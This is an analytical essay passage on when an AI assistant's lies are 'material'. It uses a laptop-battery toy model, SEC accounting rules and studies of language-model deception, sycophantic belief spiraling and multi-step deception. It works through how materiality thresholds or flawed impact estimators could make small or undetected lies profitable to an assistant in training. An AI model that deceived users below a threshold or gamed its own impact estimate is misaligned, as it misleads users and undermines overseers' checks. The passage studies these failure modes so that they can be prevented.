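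Gneezy's comparisons are also evidence that people's aversion to lying depends on the consequences. Battigalli and colleagues argue that guilt explains this pattern better than a fixed aversion does. On their account, the discomfort depends on how badly the liar lets the other person down, so it behaves more like *L* × *d* than like a constant. Many people seem to apply a rough materiality test to their own lies.

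The closest tests of language models vary other things. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play short games for points. The model picked one of two actions and sent the other player a message about its choice before that player moved. The instructions did not suggest lying. In a second version, the other player had already moved when the message arrived, so a false message could not change that player's move. Eleven of the 18 models misreported their action significantly more often when the message could still affect the other player. Eleven also did so more often in a competitive game than in one where every outcome gave zero points.

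This matches the model's prediction for *a* = 0, because false messages become less common as their effect on the listener disappears. The result is mildly reassuring about low-impact lies, but the games didn't separately reward pleasing messages, so they couldn't show what happens when such a reward exists. Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced misreporting in eight models. GPT-4 stopped misreporting entirely, while Llama 3 70B still misreported fairly often. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

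*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) varied what a person would lose by being honest. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When models had to answer immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and this preference tended to weaken as the sum rose. They were more likely to choose honesty when they reasoned first. However, the models were choosing what a person should do, not deceiving anyone themselves. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on software tasks and found that prompts offering a reward or applying pressure made some models deceive more often and others less often.

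Unlike Gneezy's comparisons, none of these three studies holds the deceiver's gain fixed and varies only the listener's loss. Researchers could easily run such an experiment by giving an assistant a reason to mislead the user about a battery, varying whether the user travels or works at a desk, and checking whether false statements become more common when the user would lose less by believing them.

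### Just below the line

Developers and regulators often prefer a threshold to a sliding penalty because it is easier to state and enforce. Suppose the rule ignores any false statement with an impact below 0.05 and applies a penalty of 50*d* to the rest. Below the threshold, the system's score is 1 + 30*d*, which rises with the impact to almost 2.5. The highest-scoring lie is therefore one with an impact just below 0.05, whereas under the proportional penalty it was one that affected nobody's choice. The threshold also creates an incentive where there was none when *a* = 0, because the score below it is then 30*d*, which is positive.

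Accountants have long faced this problem. Many companies and auditors treated misstatements of less than 5% as immaterial, as a rule of thumb. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes a 1998 complaint by Arthur Levitt, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about companies that "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then excuse them as too small to matter. The SEC said companies were increasingly using "immaterial" adjustments to manage reported earnings.

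Its staff answered with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives their interpretation and is not a formal rule. They imagine a company whose misstatements together overstate net income by 4%. Management and the auditor let them stand because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff accept the 5% threshold as a first step but not as the whole test. A small misstatement may well be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keeps the company within the terms of a loan or helps managers earn a bonus.

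In most of these cases, somebody's decision has a threshold, like the laptop buyer's at 2/3. A lender who may call in a loan when profits fall below a set figure will act on a 1% error that moves profits across that figure and ignore a 4% error that doesn't. The size of an error as a percentage of income is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes anyone's best choice, just as the size of a change in beliefs about the battery was.

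The staff also treat a manager's intent as evidence of materiality, though intent does not make a misstatement material. A manager who deliberately shifts earnings presumably expects investors to care about the result. The staff think investors would regard it as significant if managers misstated earnings by "an amount just short of a percentage threshold".

When a speaker gains only through the listener's choice, a lie is good evidence that its subject matters to that choice. The evidence is much weaker when the speaker is an assistant that gains from approval, because it may tell a pleasing falsehood about something that affects no decision. A developer therefore can't assume that everything a system misstates mattered to the user's choice.

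### A price on every false statement

The simplest way to remove the profitable region is to charge for the false statement itself. Add a flat penalty *f*, whatever the impact, and the score becomes

*a* − *f* − (*L* − *B*)*d*

If *f* is at least *a*, this is never positive. A smaller penalty reduces the limit in proportion to its size, from 0.05 to 0.025 when *f* = 0.5. The developer can apply the flat part without estimating anyone's preferences, because it depends only on whether the statement was false.

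American law already has a similar rule for company accounts. SEC staff guidance says a company may not deliberately make immaterial misstatements, because in certain circumstances they are unlawful. Companies have a separate duty to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", whether or not an error matters to investors. Small errors that ordinary systems produce generally do not breach this duty, but small errors that senior managers direct or know about as part of an effort to manage earnings almost certainly do. A company need not spend heavily to correct a trivial mistake, but leaving it in place is unlikely to be reasonable if the correction is cheap.

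OpenAI's October 2025 rule has a similar shape, since its materiality condition applies only to omissions.

The drawback is that the flat penalty has to make up for every lie the developer fails to catch. If checks find one false statement in five, *f* must be at least 5 to offset a gain of 1. It must also offset the largest gain the system could make, rather than the average one. If the checker wrongly flags 4% of true statements, a penalty of 5 lowers the reward for each true statement by 0.2 on average. Training will then discourage true statements that earn less than 0.2, so users get shorter and vaguer answers. The SEC staff limit this problem by asking whether managers acted deliberately. A developer can try to do the same by penalising only statements that contradict information the system demonstrably has, but that takes a second, harder check.

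A flat penalty also misses misleading statements that are literally true, though in *Machine Bullshit* these were associated with the largest losses after training. Extending the penalty to every false impression would punish nearly every answer, so in practice it suits statements the system has good grounds to know are false. Omissions and half-truths still need a test of importance, which leaves a region where deceiving the user is profitable.

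### Keeping the threshold uncertain

A system can aim just below a threshold only if it knows where the threshold is. *On the Real Effects of Changes in Definitions of Materiality* (Bagnoli, Godwin and Watts, 2022), a summary on a Duke University site, describes a theoretical model of a manager who decides how much to inflate a company's results. The manager profits by trading the company's shares and by raising the value of future pay, and weighs this against the expected cost of getting caught in a *material* misstatement. Investors know that the report may be inflated but can't work out by how much. In the model, a looser threshold leads to more misreporting, and more uncertainty about the threshold leads to less.

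They then compare real definitions. On their reading, the American legal standard, with its "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would care, is both the loosest and the least uncertain, so their model predicts the most misreporting under it. Wordings with "could reasonably be expected to" leave more doubt. They call "would" the tighter wording in one sentence of the summary, but treat the legal standard as the looser one in the conclusions. The prediction depends on how they read each phrase, but it does show a disadvantage of the clarity that courts and companies usually want from a standard, since a clear line is as useful to a speaker who wants to mislead as to an honest one.

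An uncertain materiality threshold doesn't always discourage misstatement, because its effect depends on how the people who enforce it respond. *Materiality Uncertainty and Earnings Misstatement* (Patterson and Smith, 2003) adds an auditor who decides how strictly to judge the evidence. If approving materially false accounts would cost the auditor more than further checking, more uncertainty about the threshold makes the auditor stricter, and the manager overstates earnings less. If further checking would cost more, greater uncertainty makes the auditor more lenient, and the manager overstates earnings more.

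The incentive model has a similar limitation. Suppose the penalty for exceeding the threshold is still 50*d*, but the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.10, and the system learns its value only after making the statement. A statement with impact *d* then exceeds the threshold with probability *d*/0.10, so the expected penalty is 500*d*² for impacts up to 0.10. The table gives the system's score under each rule, with *a* = 1 and *B* = 30 as before.

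| Penalty | Impact 0 | Impact 0.03 | Impact 0.049 | Impact 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50*d* on everything | 1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | −0.4 |
| 50*d* from a known threshold of 0.05 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.47 | −0.4 |
| 50*d* from an unknown threshold between 0 and 0.10 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| 50*d* on everything, plus a flat 1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.98 | −1.4 |

With the unknown threshold, the system's best lie has an impact of 0.03 instead of almost 0.05, and earns 1.45 instead of almost 2.5. But lies are now worth telling up to an impact of about 0.084, because the system has some chance of getting away with them. Uncertainty therefore makes a system less harmful if it can choose among many possible lies, but more harmful if it happens to have a lie with an impact of 0.07 available. Statements with no impact still earn 1. Honest speakers must also guess what they have to disclose and may mention everything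 to be safe, which is the "avalanche" the U.S. Supreme Court feared in *TSC*.

Listeners' suspicion can sometimes discourage a speaker from withholding information. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) models a company that must reveal material news but can keep quiet and risk paying damages. Investors don't know whether it has any news. Raising a very low materiality threshold a little leads the company to withhold more, but raising an already high one leads it to withhold less, because investors become so suspicious of silence that they mark down the shares, and the company would rather speak.

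This protection depends on investors who understand the rule and can penalize silence. An assistant's users rarely know what threshold its developer applies, and they usually won't infer anything if the assistant doesn't mention the battery. The first half of Dye's result is therefore more relevant to assistants.

### Errors in the estimate

So far we have assumed that the system has an exact figure for each statement's impact. In practice it would rely on an estimate from surveys, the conversation or simulated users. Suppose half of the false statements it might make have a true impact of 0.02 and half have 0.10, and the estimator predicts the other group's value for a fifth of each group. The errors cancel out on average, since the predicted and true impacts both average 0.06.

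The system doesn't make all the statements, though. It makes those predicted at 0.02, because only these pay. Four fifths of them really have an impact of 0.02 and one fifth have 0.10, so their average impact is

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036

For every thousand such statements, 36 users' choices change instead of the predicted 20, and 20 of those 36 changes come from the 200 statements in the wrong group. The estimator is unbiased overall, but it understates the impact of the lies the system tells by nearly half. Overestimates do no damage, because they lead the system to answer honestly.

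The error also depends on what share of the possible statements have a high impact. If four fifths of them had an impact of 0.10, the same estimator would leave equal numbers of high- and low-impact statements in the group predicted at 0.02, and their average impact would be 0.06. A developer who tested the estimator on ordinary conversations could find it quite accurate and still get this error in conversations about money or health, where more statements matter.

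The problem is worse if the penalty depends on the system's own estimate of impact. A statement with a true impact of 0.10 should score −1. If the system estimates the impact at 0.02, it still gets the full 30*d* from changed choices, but the penalty is only 1, so the score is 3. Training would then reward the system for underestimating its effect on people.

Companies that find mistakes in their old accounts are in this position. If a mistake is material, the company has to restate the accounts and announce this in a special filing with the SEC; otherwise it can make a quieter correction called a revision. The company judges materiality itself, subject to its auditor's review, and a restatement can bring lawsuits, a fall in the share price and, under *clawback* provisions, a demand that executives return part of their pay.

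Thompson (2017), in *Revisions Versus Restatements*, found that almost 40% of revisions met at least one common criterion for materiality, either a numerical benchmark or a circumstance like those the SEC staff list. The share was 45% in a later version of the study, described in her CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* Meeting one criterion doesn't prove that an error was material, since the criteria are factors to weigh. But in the month of the announcement, share prices did worse after revisions that met a criterion than after the others, which suggests that investors thought they mattered. There was no significant difference over a three-day window, so investors seem to have needed time to notice.

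Among errors that met a criterion, companies with clawback provisions reported 70.1% as revisions, compared with 26.8% for companies without them. The association was stronger for errors that met fewer criteria, where managers had more room for judgement. Thompson doubts that managers simply knew these errors were minor in ways the criteria miss, because that would not explain why the choice depends on whether executives might have to repay money. Companies with clawbacks may differ from the rest in other ways, so the provisions may not account for the whole gap. Still, the gap is what one would expect when the people who would lose money from a finding of materiality also decide whether an error is material.

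The obvious remedy is an estimator that the system does not control, such as a separate model or human reviewers who check a random sample of answers. Thompson's evidence on auditors suggests that independence isn't enough. Using one of the four largest audit firms made no difference to how companies used their discretion, but using an auditor who specialised in the company's industry did limit it. Goh, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Are disclosed auditor materiality thresholds informative of firms' earnings quality?*, studied 432 annual reports of listed UK companies from 2013 and 2014, when auditors had just begun to publish their materiality thresholds. Lower thresholds went with more reliable earnings figures, with some evidence that the link was stronger where the auditor was more independent and weaker where the accounts were harder to verify. This fits the prediction of Bagnoli and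 colleagues, but it does not show that a lower threshold causes better accounts, because auditors choose a threshold for each client.

An outside estimator will usually know less about the user than the assistant does, so it will be less accurate. If it misclassified a third of the statements in the example instead of a fifth, the lies it let through would have an average impact of about 0.047, so a developer who removed the system's influence over the estimate could end up with more choices changed by lies. Training can also favour whichever false statements the estimator consistently underrates, so the developer has to keep testing and updating the estimator. An auditor can inspect the company's books, but an estimator would have to read the user's conversations to know as much about the user as the assistant does.

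## When do small effects on choice add up?

An estimator can correctly measure the effect of each statement an assistant makes and still miss their combined effect. Suppose an honest answer would leave the laptop user with a 0.5 probability that the battery is good. The odds, meaning the probability of a good battery divided by the probability of a worn one, are then 1. The assistant falsely claims that the previous owner rarely used the machine and that a technician found no fault with the battery. Each claim multiplies the odds by 1.5. Either claim alone raises the odds to 1.5, a probability of 0.60, and the user doesn't buy. Both claims raise them to 2.25, a probability of 0.69, and the user buys. Each lie alone has a decision loss of 0, but together they have a loss of 50.

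A set of false statements is *jointly material* if the whole set changes the user's best choice, whether or not any single statement does. Removing one lie at a time and checking whether the choice changes back can miss this. The test works for two lies, since the user refuses the laptop if either is missing. But if the assistant adds a third lie of the same strength, the user's belief rises to 0.77, and removing any one lie only lowers it to 0.69, so they still buy. Each lie is immaterial by itself and also given the other two. To find the loss, a developer has to treat all three as one message and compare the user's final belief with the one they would have had without the lies.

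Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations between a user and a chatbot. The user starts out 50% confident in each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot mentions one piece of evidence. A user who takes the chatbot to be impartial multiplies the odds of the answer the evidence supports by 1.5, like the laptop user, so no reply moves their belief by much more than ten percentage points. But after twelve more replies for the false answer than against it, the user is over 99% confident in the false answer, which the researchers treat as the point where someone might cancel a vaccination.

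If the chatbot always picked whatever evidence best supported the user's latest opinion, and invented it when necessary, half of the simulated users became that confident of the false answer. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered this share, but it was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them also helped but didn't solve the problem. Warned users fared worse against selected facts than against invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to spot. The simulated users get no evidence from anywhere else, so these rates are weak evidence about real people. The mechanism is still a problem for any test that examines one reply at a time or looks only for false statements.

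### Twenty dollars a year

Accountants have had to decide whether to judge such errors singly or together. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), a successor to the 1999 bulletin on percentage thresholds, imagines a company that has overstated a liability by $20 a year for five years. Companies used two methods to measure the error in the fifth year:

- The *rollover* method counts only the error that arose in that year's income, which is $20.
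- The *iron curtain* method counts the whole error on the balance sheet at the end of the year, which is $100.

Under the rollover method, a company can build up a large error from yearly amounts that each look immaterial. Some companies then argued that the wrong balance should stay in their books forever, because removing it would cause a material error in one year's income. The staff told companies to use both methods and to adjust the accounts if either figure is material.

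An assistant's developer could make the rollover mistake by treating whatever the user already believes as the correct baseline for the next message. Suppose ten messages raise an honest belief of 0.5 to 0.8 in steps of 0.03, with 300 at stake and users' thresholds evenly spread. Measured from the belief just before it, each message has an expected loss of 300 × ½ × 0.03² = 0.135, and the ten losses add up to 1.35. But the expected loss from holding 0.8 when the honest belief is 0.5 is 300 × ½ × 0.3² = 13.5. The developer would miss nine tenths of the loss even after adding up all ten messages, because the loss grows with the square of the error.

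Comparing the user's current belief with the honest one is equivalent to the iron curtain method, and it also has a weakness. If the company corrects the whole $100 in the fifth year, its balance sheet is right, but that year's expenses are $80 too low. The iron curtain method doesn't count this as an error. Similarly, suppose an assistant reports a battery's health every month and overstates it by 2 points, then 4, and so on up to 10. If it silently switches to the true figure in the sixth month, the user sees a sudden drop and may replace a battery that is ageing normally. When a correction would materially distort the current year, the staff's remedy is that the company must also correct the earlier years' statements, even though the errors in those years were immaterial. By the same reasoning, the assistant should tell the user that its earlier reports were too high.

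### A small effect on many users

Suppose a single false statement changes the choice of one user in a thousand. An experiment would need nearly four million people in each group to detect a rise in purchases from 50% to 50.1%, so the developer will probably never measure the effect. If ten million users read the statement, it changes the choices of 10,000 of them, who lose an average of 12.5 each, or 125,000 in total.

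American consumer law can cover small harms that add up under its rules on unfair practices, which are separate from its rules on deception. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC wrote that it was not concerned with trivial harms, but that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". The agency also weighs the injury against any benefits of the practice and the costs of a remedy.

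That second step is necessary because the burden of avoiding a false impression can also grow with the number of users. If an honest answer needs an extra sentence, and reading it is equivalent to a loss of 0.02 per user, ten million users lose 200,000 to avoid a loss of 125,000. The comparison comes out the same for any number of users. The number matters when the developer can remove the error once for everybody, for instance by correcting an entry in a product database. A repair that costs 50,000 is not worthwhile for a thousand users, who lose 12.5 in total, but it is for ten million. Often the true sentence is no longer than the false one, so there is no extra reading to weigh against the loss.

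A limit on the impact of each message doesn't account for the total effect across users. The earlier model's rule, which disregarded any impact below 0.05, would allow a statement that changes almost 500,000 choices among ten million users.

Evidence from actual use suggests that serious cases are a small share of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. The paper adds that even low rates mean meaningful numbers of people, given how many use assistants. The researchers rarely saw what users did afterwards, so the figure measures the potential to mislead rather than how often choices changed.

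### Decisions nobody foresaw

The desk user buys the laptop whether or not the battery is good, so a lie that raises their belief that it is good from 0.5 to 0.9 has no effect on the purchase. But they keep the belief, and suppose that each year there is a one in ten chance of another decision that depends on the battery, such as whether to lend the machine to a colleague who travels. If 300 is at stake and the threshold for that decision is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, each such decision has an expected loss of 300 × ½ × 0.4² = 24. The lie therefore causes an expected loss of 2.4 a year for as long as the user believes it.

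That could be a long time, because the habit of keeping the machine plugged in makes the lie immaterial to the purchase and also hides it.

A false belief can change which decisions a person later faces. As Sharma and colleagues point out, people who act on distorted beliefs may end up in situations that reflect the distortion. If the desk user gives away their old laptop because the new one seems fit for travel, they will have fewer options when they do have to travel. An analyst who, at the time of the purchase, listed the decisions the user was likely to face would have missed this one, because it resulted from the lie.

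Work done in many stages has the same structure. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on a chain of 14 consulting tasks, in which early market estimates feed into a later launch plan. The tested model did the work, a second model supervised it, and a third looked for deception. The third model flagged between 21% and 79% of exchanges, depending on which model did the work. It found 7.1% more deceptive instances when it saw the whole history than when it judged only the step after each disruptive event. Some of the extra cases were omissions or misstatements several turns after the event that prompted them.

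The gain from the longer view is modest, so most of the deception was visible within single tasks. But the test counts deceptive acts without measuring their effect on the final plan. An invented market figure may look trivial in the second task but determine the budget in the fourteenth. In their case studies, Xu and colleagues describe "chains of deception", where a model drifts from its instructions and eventually makes things up unless the supervisor explicitly corrects it.

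Recital 29 of the EU AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's AI Act site, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time" among the significant harms that manipulative systems can cause. This widens what counts as harm, but the Act's ban on these systems still applies only where a decision changes.

### What a doubted report is worth

So far the loss has fallen on people who believed something false. Lies can also make true reports less useful. Suppose half of all batteries are good, and the assistant always calls a good battery good but also calls a worn one good in a fraction *r* of cases. The traveller can't tell which cases these are. If they buy whenever the report is favourable, they expect

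0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × *r* × 200 = 50 − 100*r*

Without a report they would not buy and would get 0, so this is what the report is worth to them.

| Worn batteries called good (*r*) | Chance the battery is good after a favourable report | Worth of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 40 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0 |

At *r* = 0.5, a favourable report leaves the traveller exactly at their threshold of 2/3. If *r* is higher, they are better off ignoring the assistant.

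Now suppose the assistant never misleads travellers but calls every worn battery good when it talks to desk users, who make up half of its users and buy regardless. None of these lies changes a purchase, yet across all users the assistant calls half of the worn batteries good. A traveller who learns this overall rate, and doesn't know that the assistant is honest with travellers, has no reason to act on its reports and loses the 50 that an honest report was worth. Lower rates can also cost travellers money. If the shop will test a battery for 30, a traveller should pay for the test after a favourable report once they believe *r* is above about 0.18. The test is wasted money, because the assistant's reports to travellers are always true.

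The developer could explain that the assistant lies only where the lie makes no difference, but the traveller would then have to trust the assistant to sort users correctly. If it mistakes a fifth of travellers for desk users, *r* is 0.2 for travellers and the report is worth 30.

All of this assumes that users know roughly how often the assistant misleads them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people work this out. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for particular answers. For some students the model was right in the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. In the fifth, it argued against an answer the student had given with little confidence:

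| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 95% persuaded | 61% persuaded |
| Students got no feedback | 90% persuaded | 89% persuaded |

In a further experiment, the fifth question was one the student had answered confidently and correctly. With feedback, the reliable model persuaded 67% of students to abandon their answer and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust started high and fell only when students saw proof of errors.

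This weakens the argument that users will punish small lies by withdrawing their trust. Feedback is least likely when a lie doesn't affect what the user does, so an assistant could tell many such lies before anyone doubted it. Users may also go on trusting reports that are no longer worth trusting. A traveller who never learns *r* keeps buying after every favourable report, and loses money on average once *r* exceeds 0.5.

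When people do notice misleading explanations, their trust falls with repetition. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), a study of misleading AI explanations, average trust was 4.1 after people had detected one and nearly 2.0 after they had detected ten in a row. Runs of honest explanations raised it from 4.2 to above 5.8. People who catch ten misleading explanations in a row may have been more suspicious to begin with, so repetition may not explain the whole fall.

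Whether the truth comes out also depends on what the speaker wants the listener to do. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025) models a speaker who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision. If the action the speaker prefers reveals nothing about the truth, listeners never abandon the slanted report. Under another condition, full disclosure serves the speaker better over time. A shop that exaggerates will eventually lose credibility, because travellers who buy from it discover the exaggeration. An assistant that uses false warnings about a cheaper laptop to steer them towards a more expensive one may keep its credibility, because they never test the laptop they refused.

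### Counting the effects together

These are all losses in users' decisions, so a choice-based definition of materiality covers them if they are counted jointly. Applying the definition is much harder, because a system would have to count them jointly while deciding what to write.

The system can count its lies to a user together only if it remembers all of them, including those from earlier conversations. If its memory resets when the user opens a new chat, its count returns to zero while the user's belief stays at 0.60, and the second lie looks as harmless as the first. It would also need to know what other sources have told the user. The first lie is harmless only if no second one follows, so the system has to predict its later statements or commit to not lying again.

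A fixed allowance would make the prediction unnecessary. A user who starts at 0.5 with a threshold of 2/3 won't buy as long as the lies together multiply the odds by less than 2, so after one lie that multiplies them by 1.5, another could multiply them by up to 1.33. But a user who starts at 0.5 with a threshold of 0.55 would buy after the first lie. A system that gains from each lie also has a reason to use up the whole allowance, as companies did with the 5% rule.

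The system could instead track the gap between what the user believes and what they would believe if it had answered honestly, much as belief misalignment measures how far the user's beliefs are from the truth over a dialogue. It would then need no list of past lies, but it would need the honest answer to every question, so giving a false one would no longer save any effort.

The developer can count effects across users more easily than the system can, since the developer knows how many people receive similar answers. But the estimated impact per person must be precise. If ten million people read a statement, an error of 0.001 in its estimated impact per reader adds up to an error of 10,000 choices. Estimating effects on a user's later decisions requires a forecast of the user's life over several years. The effect on trust depends on which lies people discover and whether they tell others.

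Joint counting also needs records that link one person's conversations. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not follow how a belief built up across conversations. The full record would list each user's false beliefs, which makes the privacy problem of inferred preferences worse.

An assistant that gives honest and relevant answers doesn't need most of this, because it has no lies to keep below a limit. It still has to watch for one-sided selection of facts, as shown by the simulated chatbot that stated only true ones. To do that, it needs to check whether the evidence it has mentioned so far is a fair sample of what it knows. This check requires the conversation and the assistant's own knowledge, but no estimate of the user's threshold.
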